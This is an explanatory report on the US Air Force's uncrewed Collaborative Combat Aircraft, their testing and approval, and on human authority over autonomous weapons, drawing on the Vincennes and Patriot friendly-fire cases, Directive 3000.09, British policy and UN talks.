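The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters, carry extra sensors and missiles, and take some of the risks pilots now face. The first two types are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. The Y marks a prototype, and the Air Force drops it for production aircraft.

The design separates flight-critical software from mission software. The aircraft's maker supplies the flight-critical software, which keeps the aircraft stable and moves its control surfaces. The mission software, which may come from another company, determines where the aircraft goes and what it does there. For example, the mission software might command a turn towards a target, and the flight-critical software would calculate how to make the turn without losing control. The Air Force can therefore replace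 the mission software without repeating all the work on the flight controls.

The two communicate through a government-owned interface, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). According to ExecutiveGov, it lets mission software move between aircraft. The Air Force publishes the standard openly so that new companies can write software for it.

A common interface saves a great deal of engineering. Connecting software from six companies to two types of aircraft would take 12 custom connections. With a shared interface, each company and each aircraft type needs only one connection, for a total of eight. With ten types of aircraft, the totals would be 60 and 16. But testers still have just as many combinations of software and aircraft to consider, because a tactic that works on an aircraft that turns tightly may fail on one that turns more slowly, even if every message between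 the software and the aircraft is correct.

In February 2026 the Air Force announced in *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* that it had validated the interface on both prototypes, using RTX Collins software on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI software on the YFQ-44A. According to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the YFQ-42A carried out commands from a ground operator for more than four hours. These tests showed that the interface works with two combinations of aircraft and software. They were weaker evidence that a company's software can move from one aircraft to the other, because the announcement describes each program on only one type.

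### First flights, a crash and production

The table gives the main events in the programme up to November 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | The YFQ-42A first flies |
| October 2025 | The YFQ-44A first flies |
| February 2026 | The Air Force announces that it has validated the interface |
| 6 April 2026 | A YFQ-42A crashes shortly after take-off |
| 20 May 2026 | YFQ-42A test flights resume |
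| 17 June 2026 | The Air Force announces production contracts for both types |
| July 2026 | The YFQ-44A fires its first missile |
| October 2026 | An F-22 pilot directs a YFQ-44A, and several CCA fly in formation |
| November 2026 | The YFQ-42A fires a missile from its internal weapons bay |

The crash in April destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes it to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot uses the weight to calculate how much lift the wings must produce, and the centre of gravity to predict how far a control movement will tip the nose. If the centre of gravity is further back than the autopilot calculated, the aircraft is less stable and may respond too strongly to commands.

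Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the company had designed a new autopilot for this aircraft. The fault was therefore in the flight-control software, not in the replaceable mission software that chooses tactics. Separating the two can protect an aircraft from some bad decisions by the mission software, but only if the flight-control software is sound.

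The Air Force approved production four weeks after the flights resumed and four months ahead of schedule. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that the service did not disclose the contracts' value or how many aircraft each company would build. The Air Force planned to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade. In September it raised its target to at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, 2026).

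The Air Force is buying the mission software separately. Six companies are in a six-year contract pool, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI) began the first of two six-month rounds of competition. The service expects to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* explains that the service will pay a supplier's full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs, judged partly by their feedback. This gives companies a reason to listen to operators, although favourable feedback does not show that operators' trust is calibrated.

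### What the weapons and tactics tests showed

Both types worked up to a missile launch in stages. They first carried inert weapons, which let testers check how each aircraft handled with the extra weight. Testers then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon, and whether the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely. Each stage added only a few new risks, which would have made any problem easier to trace.

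The YFQ-44A's first missile launch also tested how an operator tasks the aircraft. In TWZ's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, Anduril says its software received a target's track, and an operator then tasked the aircraft from beyond direct radio range. The U.S. Air Force stressed that people kept oversight of the weapon's release. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, notes that the YFQ-42A was the first aircraft of this kind to fire from an internal bay, which helps it avoid radar.

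Both tests used a digital target. The launches showed that each aircraft could receive an order and safely release a real missile, but a simulated target cannot hide or jam a radar as an enemy aircraft would. The aircraft were also given the target's digital track, so they did not have to find and identify a real target.

The October flights came closer to testing tactics. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* describes how an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad instructions, which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. This matters because a fighter pilot has little attention to spare for flying a second aircraft. The result would be more informative if it showed how often the pilot had to correct the software, or how much attention the task took.

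On 26 October, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several collaborative combat aircraft in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) calls the formation a first. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* reports that the company did not disclose how many aircraft took part or which types they were. The number matters because two aircraft form only one pair that could collide, while ten form 45.

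### Australia, Britain and the rest of Europe

Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, developed in Australia, first flew in February 2021. In December 2025 it destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120 missile while working with crewed aircraft. Shortly before, Turkey's Kizilelma had shot down a target with a radar-guided missile. These tests were more demanding than the American launches in one respect, because they involved a physical target, but shooting down a drone on a test range is still much easier than fighting an opponent who responds.

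Britain has announced a programme, Storm Fighter, to develop uncrewed aircraft that accompany its fighters. BAE Systems has also presented an aircraft for electronic warfare and precision strikes, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Autonomous combat aircraft unveiled for Royal Air Force missions*. An unveiling can show what a manufacturer intends to build, but it is not evidence that the aircraft will work.

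In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let software from the German company Helsing choose manoeuvres for long-range air combat in a Gripen E fighter, with a pilot on board. Shephard Media's *AI mission-autonomy software integration and partnerships see progress across CCA efforts* reports that European programmes have also begun to integrate such software into uncrewed prototypes. The American company General Atomics plans to build versions of its aircraft in Germany, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026). European forces could save time by buying a design that has already flown, but would still have to decide whether the American evidence is enough for their own airspace and missions.

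### How military approval differs from civil certification

An air force usually approves its own aircraft, which an airline can't do. In the United States, the FAA controls civil airspace, but the armed forces decide whether their own aircraft are fit to fly. Specialist Air Force engineers compare a design with airworthiness criteria. If the design falls short, they assess the danger and ask a senior official either to accept that danger or to require a change.

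American military programmes classify each hazard by its severity and likelihood, and higher risks need approval from more senior officials. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but a high one must go to the service's top acquisition official. Severity covers financial loss as well as injury, so losing an expensive uncrewed aircraft can count as catastrophic even if nobody is hurt. Civil regulators normally set a limit that a design must meet, but a military official can knowingly approve a design that exceeds the usual limit if the mission is important enough.

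The K-MAX flights illustrate why this can be reasonable. Let p be the chance that the helicopter crashes on a delivery, k the average number of deaths a crash would cause, and c the average number of deaths if a convoy made the same delivery. Flying saves lives overall if

pk < c.

Suppose that one convoy delivery in 500 causes a death, and that one helicopter crash in 20 does. The helicopter could then crash on almost one delivery in 25 and still kill fewer people than the convoy. These figures are invented, and no force could keep losing helicopters at that rate, but they illustrate how acceptable risk depends on the danger of the alternative. The helicopter also protects soldiers but could fall on villagers, so the people who bear the risk may not be the people who benefit.

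The weakness of self-approval is that the organisation that wants the aircraft also decides whether it is safe enough. Britain changed its system after a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An independent review in 2009 found serious failures in the aircraft's safety case, including an assumption that a type with a long service record must be safe. Britain then created the Military Aviation Authority, which is separate from the units that fly the aircraft but still part of the defence ministry.

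The Air Force and General Atomics investigated the YFQ-42A crash jointly. The company said that "technical authorities endorsed the software changes" before flights resumed (quoted in Defense One, 2026). The customer and the manufacturer know the aircraft best, but both also wanted the programme to continue. After the 737 MAX crashes, by contrast, outside investigators published detailed findings that other manufacturers and regulators could use.

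### Building evidence without testing everything

No programme can fly every mission against every possible opponent, so testers look for cheaper ways to gather evidence. *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) proposes testing a new safety system on a borrowed aircraft before any weapons programme depends on it. Agte is a US Navy officer who manages aviation programmes, and the paper is mainly about earning the trust of the managers who decide what to buy.

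They argue that these managers have good reason to prefer older equipment. A new component that fails during a programme's own tests can delay everything else and increase costs, so managers may reject a better system just because it has a shorter track record. Testing the new component separately gives engineers time to find faults, redesign it and try again without delaying a larger programme.

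A system that ends a missile's test flight if the missile strays is a simple form of run-time assurance, with ending the flight as the backup action. Traditionally, a person watches the missile and sends a radio command to destroy it, which becomes difficult when the missile flies beyond the range of ground equipment. The new system uses satellite navigation to detect automatically when the missile has broken a safety rule.

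On 13 September 2025 the team tested the system on a crewed NASA aircraft that stood in for a missile. When the aircraft crossed virtual boundaries, the system issued the correct termination commands. It also responded correctly to a simulated loss of satellite navigation, and disabled itself when the aircraft passed through a "gate" beyond which the rules no longer called for termination. The radio equipment captured more than 99.99% of the data, with brief losses when the aircraft banked and blocked its antenna. The flight cost less than half as much as similar tests by traditional methods.

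Tests on a borrowed aircraft are good evidence that the decision rules and radio equipment work together in flight. Agte and colleagues go further and call the data comparable in applicability to data from traditional tests, but a missile experiences much stronger acceleration, vibration and heat than a crewed aircraft, and flies faster. If the system takes one second to act, an aircraft flying at 150 metres per second would travel 150 metres past the boundary, while a missile at 1,000 metres per second would travel a kilometre. Engineers can use the borrowed aircraft to remove many faults cheaply, but the final evidence still has to come from a missile.

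A Navy demonstration in September 2026 addressed the gap between what planners want and what an autonomous aircraft does. *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) describes how planners set each aircraft's role, timing, authority and limits in the Navy's existing planning system. New software called Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning then translated the plan into instructions for an MQ-20, a General Atomics drone standing in for a future combat aircraft. The test covered the whole process, from writing the plan to reviewing the results of the flight.

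Written limits make autonomous behaviour easier to test. If a plan forbids an aircraft to leave an area or descend below 5,000 feet, testers can run thousands of simulated missions and check for violations without deciding whether every turn was the best one. But translating the plan into a file for the software could introduce errors. If the planner means 5,000 feet above the ground and the software reads it as 5,000 feet above sea level, the aircraft could follow its instructions and hit a mountain. Testers therefore need to compare the aircraft's behaviour with the planner's intention as well as with the translated file.

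### Whether rapid fielding builds trust or outruns testing

Supporters of rapid fielding argue that operators learn what a machine can do by using it, and that early mistakes are less harmful than mistakes in a war. After the YFQ-42A crash, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, told Breaking Defense that the response supported the programme's decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". An uncrewed prototype can crash on a range without killing a pilot, so the Air Force can take more risks in testing it than it would with a crewed fighter.

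A larger fleet also produces some kinds of evidence much faster. To show with 95% confidence that an aircraft crashes no more than once in 10,000 flight hours, the Air Force would need about 30,000 hours without a crash. At 200 hours a year each, ten prototypes would take 15 years to reach that total, while 150 aircraft would take one year. Early fielding also exposes problems that test pilots may not notice, such as how ground crews can safely service an aircraft with nobody in the cockpit.

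But a mistake could be expensive. By the same calculation, if the true rate were one crash in 1,000 hours, 150 aircraft would suffer about 30 crashes in that first year. Engineers would also have to fix any fault across the whole fleet instead of in two prototypes.

The order of events gives critics a stronger argument. The Air Force committed to production before either type had fired a missile and about a year before it expects to choose the main supplier of mission software. Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026) interprets the early decision as a sign that the service was satisfied with the tests and trusted its suppliers. That may be true, but the decision could equally reflect urgency, and buyers' confidence is not evidence of how the aircraft will perform.

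Keeping the tactical software separate from the flight-critical software answers part of this criticism. The Air Force can reasonably start building an airframe while companies are still improving the tactical software, because it can install a better version later. Shield AI expects the service eventually to fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. After such an update, the record of the airframe and flight-critical software would still apply, but much of the evidence about the aircraft's tactics would not.

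Rapid fielding is therefore easier to justify for the aircraft than for the software that makes its combat decisions. Thousands of ordinary flights can reveal weak engines and faulty autopilots, but not how the software will react to an enemy. Both types were due to join the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. Such exercises would provide better evidence about tactics if the opposing side were free to deceive the software and the Air Force recorded every time a person had to correct it.

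## Human authority over weapons that select targets

An air force that lets software choose tactics must also decide whether the software may choose targets. Navies and air-defence units faced that decision long before it arose for combat drones. Since the early 1980s, some of their weapons have been able to fire at targets that nobody approved individually.

### How defensive weapons divide the work

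An air-defence crew and its equipment have to detect an object, classify it, decide whether to fire, and stop an attack that is going wrong. Three American systems show how people and machines share these jobs. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship from missiles that have passed its other defences. Aegis connects the radars and missiles of a cruiser or destroyer. Patriot is a ground-based missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles.

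| | Phalanx | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Classify | Machine, from speed and path, without checking whether the target is friendly | Machine and crew together | Machine, though the crew can overrule it |
| Decide to fire | Machine in automatic mode, crew in manual | Usually the crew; machine in the most automatic mode | Machine in automatic mode, crew in semi-automatic |
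| Stop | Crew can hold fire | Crew can block firing | Crew can hold fire |

In the automatic modes, people make their main decisions before a target appears. Officers on an Aegis ship write rules called doctrine statements and choose when to switch them on. Under one such rule, the system might attack anything that flies towards the ship from a certain direction above a certain speed.

Navies gave machines this authority because a missile skimming the sea stays below the horizon until it is close. If a radar is h₁ metres above the water and a missile is h₂ metres above it, the radar can first see the missile at a distance of about

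d = 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres.

A radar 20 metres up would detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. The table shows how long the crew would then have to respond, and how long the missile would spend in the last 1.5 kilometres, where a gun might be able to hit it.

| Missile speed | From detection to impact | Last 1.5 km |
|---|---:|---:|
| 300 m/s | 92 seconds | 5 seconds |
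| 900 m/s | 31 seconds | 1.7 seconds |

A crew could approve a shot at one slow missile. If four fast missiles arrived together, the crew would have less than eight seconds for each, and nobody could approve the gun's shots one at a time.

A weapon that selects targets quickly but by crude criteria can fire at the wrong thing. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of chaff, metallic material that decoys missiles. A Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

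### The airliner that USS Vincennes shot down

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed an F-14 fighter was attacking them.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's inquiry, which compared the ship's recorded data with what the crew had reported to one another.

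| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,000 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 455 knots |
| Transponder | A civilian code | A military code linked to F-14s |

An operator had left the identification equipment pointing at the airport after the airliner had flown on, so the military code probably came from another aircraft. The crew made the other errors in reading and relaying accurate data. Fogarty concluded that stress and an expectation of attack may have led them to distort the data unconsciously. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

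Aegis correctly measured that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members trusted a colleague's spoken report that it was diving. The large screens made this mistake easier because they did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, operators had to compare successive altitude readings during a gun battle, when they had little time to check. The admiral who reviewed the inquiry recommended improving the displays.

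### The aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait mistakenly shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew. Britain's board of inquiry found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent an electronic request for identification, received no reply and fired in self-defence.

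The British board blamed several factors:

- The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad and did not reflect the weapons Iraq was likely to have.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without warning its crew.
- The battery was operating without its full communications equipment, so it had a poorer picture of the air traffic.
- The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats and not on spotting false alarms.

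The crew had about a minute to decide. According to the board, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado when the aircraft's path changed.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the next loss in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's destruction, commanders ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April a battery's screen showed what looked like a ballistic missile, and a headquarters told the battery to ready its launchers. The battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered an attack. The missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar he mistook for an enemy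 one.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the places it was defending, and that at least eight of the engagements had succeeded. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. If Patriot had mistaken one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced about 41 false alarms, compared with nine real missiles. An error rate of one in 10,000 would still have produced about four. The actual number of chances for error was higher, because about 60 Patriot units were monitoring the same airspace.

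The board concluded that largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The same level of trust in automation would have been well calibrated in a mass attack, but it led to misuse in Iraq.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

In 2012 the Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09. The Federation of American Scientists quotes its definition of an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". This definition depends on what the weapon does, not how its software works, so it includes Phalanx in automatic mode, even though Phalanx follows fixed rules.

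The current edition of the directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although people sometimes say it does. A commander who switches on an automatic defence for ten minutes in a limited area may meet the requirement for human judgment without approving each shot.

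Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Michael Horowitz, who led the office responsible for the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that a new working group would assemble the information these officials need but would not change who decides.

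Some weapons do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, such as a homing missile that a person fires at a chosen target;
- supervised defences that protect bases, ships or vehicles from fast or massed attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming, against equipment.

The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review. The directive does not apply at all to mines, cyber operations or unarmed systems. Phalanx and Patriot fall under the exemption for supervised defences. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft that attacks only targets a person selects would count as semi-autonomous, while one that chose its own targets would need the senior review.

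Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's testing requirements. Testers must check that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it finishes an attack within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must stop or request further instructions. Software changes require further testing. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the system is doing and switch it off. These requirements address several of the failures in 2003, although it is hard to reproduce 41,000 friendly sorties on a test range.

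### Criticism of "appropriate"

The 2023 edition of the directive again left its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", undefined, as the Arms Control Association observed. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify the phrase. The vague wording makes it difficult to show that any particular weapon violates the directive.

The vagueness is defensible on practical grounds, because a gun that shoots at incoming missiles needs a different amount of human control from a drone that hunts vehicles in a town. The phrase also matters diplomatically. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) noted in its annotated copy of the directive that the wording had been a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations, so changing it would have been very significant.

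A flexible standard means little without a strict review, and outsiders can't judge how strict this one is. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that the Pentagon declined to discuss any particular weapon when asked about the process. The public therefore has no list of approved or rejected designs.

### Pressure to revise the rules in 2026

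In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new guidance on how its forces choose targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a chapter on an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible, because the guidance describes a possible future and the official was describing current practice.

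On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI and for reliable, controllable systems, and keeps commanders accountable for how their forces use them. The memorandum does not specify new wording for the directive. The 2023 edition appears to be the latest the Pentagon has published in full.

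Gallego (2026), a US senator, questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyse the risk to American troops. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, both by autonomous weapons and by software that recommends targets to people. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident that would lead an ally to restrict American access to its bases or airspace. The Patriot losses make the friendly-fire question reasonable, because those crews were using a system that had been in service for years.

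The Pentagon has also shortened other approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a memo of 28 September sets a ten-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons, once reviewers have the information they need. Commanders must now weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon. Weighing both makes sense if a base has no other protection from drones, but ten days leaves little time to question the test evidence.

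The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, has found weaknesses in how the Pentagon follows its AI guidelines. It surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, out of more than 300. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach these principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The projects included surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage, so the survey does not show that unsafe weapons are in service.

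General-purpose AI models became part of the debate in February 2026, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed publicly over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to keep restrictions on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that troops depend on. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

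### Britain's rules and the legal review of weapons

Britain regulates AI more than the type of weapon. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI throughout the armed forces, including in logistics and planning. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the most serious to senior officials or ministers. They must also show how they will meet five principles, including human responsibility, reliability and an adequate understanding of how the system works.

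The two countries' rules therefore cover different systems. Software that only recommends targets falls within JSP 936 if it uses AI, but it does not need the American senior review because a person still selects the target. An automatic gun that follows fixed rules is an autonomous weapon under the American directive, but may not count as AI in Britain.

For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase as open to interpretation as the American one. The British government also says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, whereas the American directive provides a way to approve them.

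Both countries also review whether new weapons are lawful. Britain must do this under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts reviews under its own policy. Reviewers ask, for example, whether forces can direct the weapon at a military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering.

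A reviewer can assess most shells from their design and measured effects. The assessment of a weapon that selects targets also depends on its surroundings, because software that reliably recognises a tank in an empty desert may confuse it with a bulldozer near a building site. A useful review must therefore specify where and how forces may use the weapon. It must also cover major software updates, which will be difficult if companies revise tactical software overnight.

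### The UN talks

A treaty could apply the same limits to many countries. Governments have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or that forces cannot aim at a particular target. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

In September 2026, delegates to the talks accepted a non-binding text that could lead to international rules, according to The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots urged states to use this work as the basis for a treaty in their joint statement, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). They wanted one year of negotiations on a protocol that would ban some autonomous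 weapons and regulate others.

A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with a pledge to hold more talks on autonomous weapons and develop new rules within two years. The agreement leaves open whether any future rules will bind states. About 100 countries supported legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The Swiss chair called the agreement a significant achievement, but many campaigners fear that the technology will develop faster than the diplomacy.

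Some observers suggest negotiating outside the convention, where no single state would have a veto. Governments banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could influence what other countries consider acceptable without binding the main producers. Compliance would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count launchers, but the same Patriot equipment can need a person's approval to fire in one mode and not in another.

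### Whether soldiers have grounds for trust

In "Trust but Verify" (2018), Heather Roff and David Danks question whether soldiers can ever have good reasons to trust an autonomous weapon. They distinguish two kinds of trust. One depends only on predictability, as when a soldier trusts a rifle to fire. The other depends on understanding someone's values, beliefs and dispositions, which lets a soldier trust a colleague to act well in a situation new to both of them.

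Roff and Danks argue that a truly autonomous weapon will not be predictable enough for the first kind of trust, because it is designed to choose its own actions in changing conditions. Soldiers would then need something like the second, deeper kind, but the way armed forces buy equipment and train people gives them no opportunity to develop it. For example, a unit might receive a finished weapon shortly before deployment, without having seen how it behaves when its instructions conflict. Roff and Danks propose changes to acquisition, training and deployment to help soldiers develop this trust.

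One reply is that commanders can make the weapon's task narrow enough that its behaviour is predictable in the ordinary sense. A drone that may attack only radar transmitters, inside a marked area and for 20 minutes, can surprise its users in fewer ways than one ordered to find the enemy. Run-time monitors can enforce the area and the time limit. Soldiers can also rely on the people behind a machine, as some test pilots did with Auto GCAS.

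This reply works for limited defensive tasks, but it gives up much of what makes autonomy attractive. The limits also can't settle every case, since a radar inside the area may stand next to a hospital. Roff and Danks's objection remains strong for tasks that need this kind of judgement. Frequent updates strengthen it, because a soldier who has learned how one version behaves may have to start again with the next.

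### Whether machines make fewer mistakes

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no fear for its own life, so it can wait for better information. It also need not interpret contradictory evidence to fit prior expectations, as Arkin and others think the crew of the Vincennes did.

Aegis's accurate record of the airliner's climb supports part of this argument. But measuring a climb is easier than deciding that an aircraft is hostile. If officers had set an automatic system to fire at any aircraft that approached from Bandar Abbas and did not answer warnings, it could have destroyed the airliner even with every measurement correct. The Patriot classifier also mistook a Tornado for a missile, though fear could not have affected it.

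Human error is also usually more varied than machine error. The captains of the Vincennes and the Sides reached different conclusions about the same aircraft, whereas every battery with the same software and settings will tend to misclassify the same flight path. Machines could therefore make fewer errors on average and still make several in one night. Armed forces would need to compare people and machines under the same conditions, including deception, and on the harm each kind of error causes, but public combat records fall far short of allowing this comparison.

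### Whether a person with seconds to decide has control

Many critics doubt that human approval means much when a machine has already classified the target and the operator has only seconds to respond. The Tornado's destruction supports their view. The crew that shot it down could have refused, but their training, the warning on the screen and the fear of being hit all encouraged them to fire.

The value of human approval depends on whether the person refuses wrong attacks more often than right ones. The table shows three patterns of refusal for the earlier example of 41 false alarms and nine real missiles, assuming that every shot hits.

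| Crew's response | Friendly aircraft destroyed | Missiles that get through |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approves every attack | 41 | 0 |
| Refuses 10% of attacks at random | 37 | 1 |
| Refuses 90% of false alarms and 10% of real ones | 4 | 1 |

A crew that refuses a tenth of engagements at random keeps a human in the loop but adds no judgement. Switching the system off for a tenth of the time would have the same result. To do better, operators need information the machine has not already used, such as the planned routes of friendly aircraft, or enough time for the evidence to change. The Tornado's crew might have survived if the battery had waited.

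The best reply to the critics is that people can exercise control before the moment of firing. They can tighten the classification criteria, keep friendly aircraft away from the battery, or require approval for each shot when incoming missiles are rare and allow automatic fire only during a mass attack. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement in running Patriot, and changes to its software, displays and training to make that possible. Earlier control suits fast defensive weapons because commanders have hours to choose a setting but only seconds to approve a shot. But commanders have to understand what each setting will do, as the loss of the F/A-18 showed.
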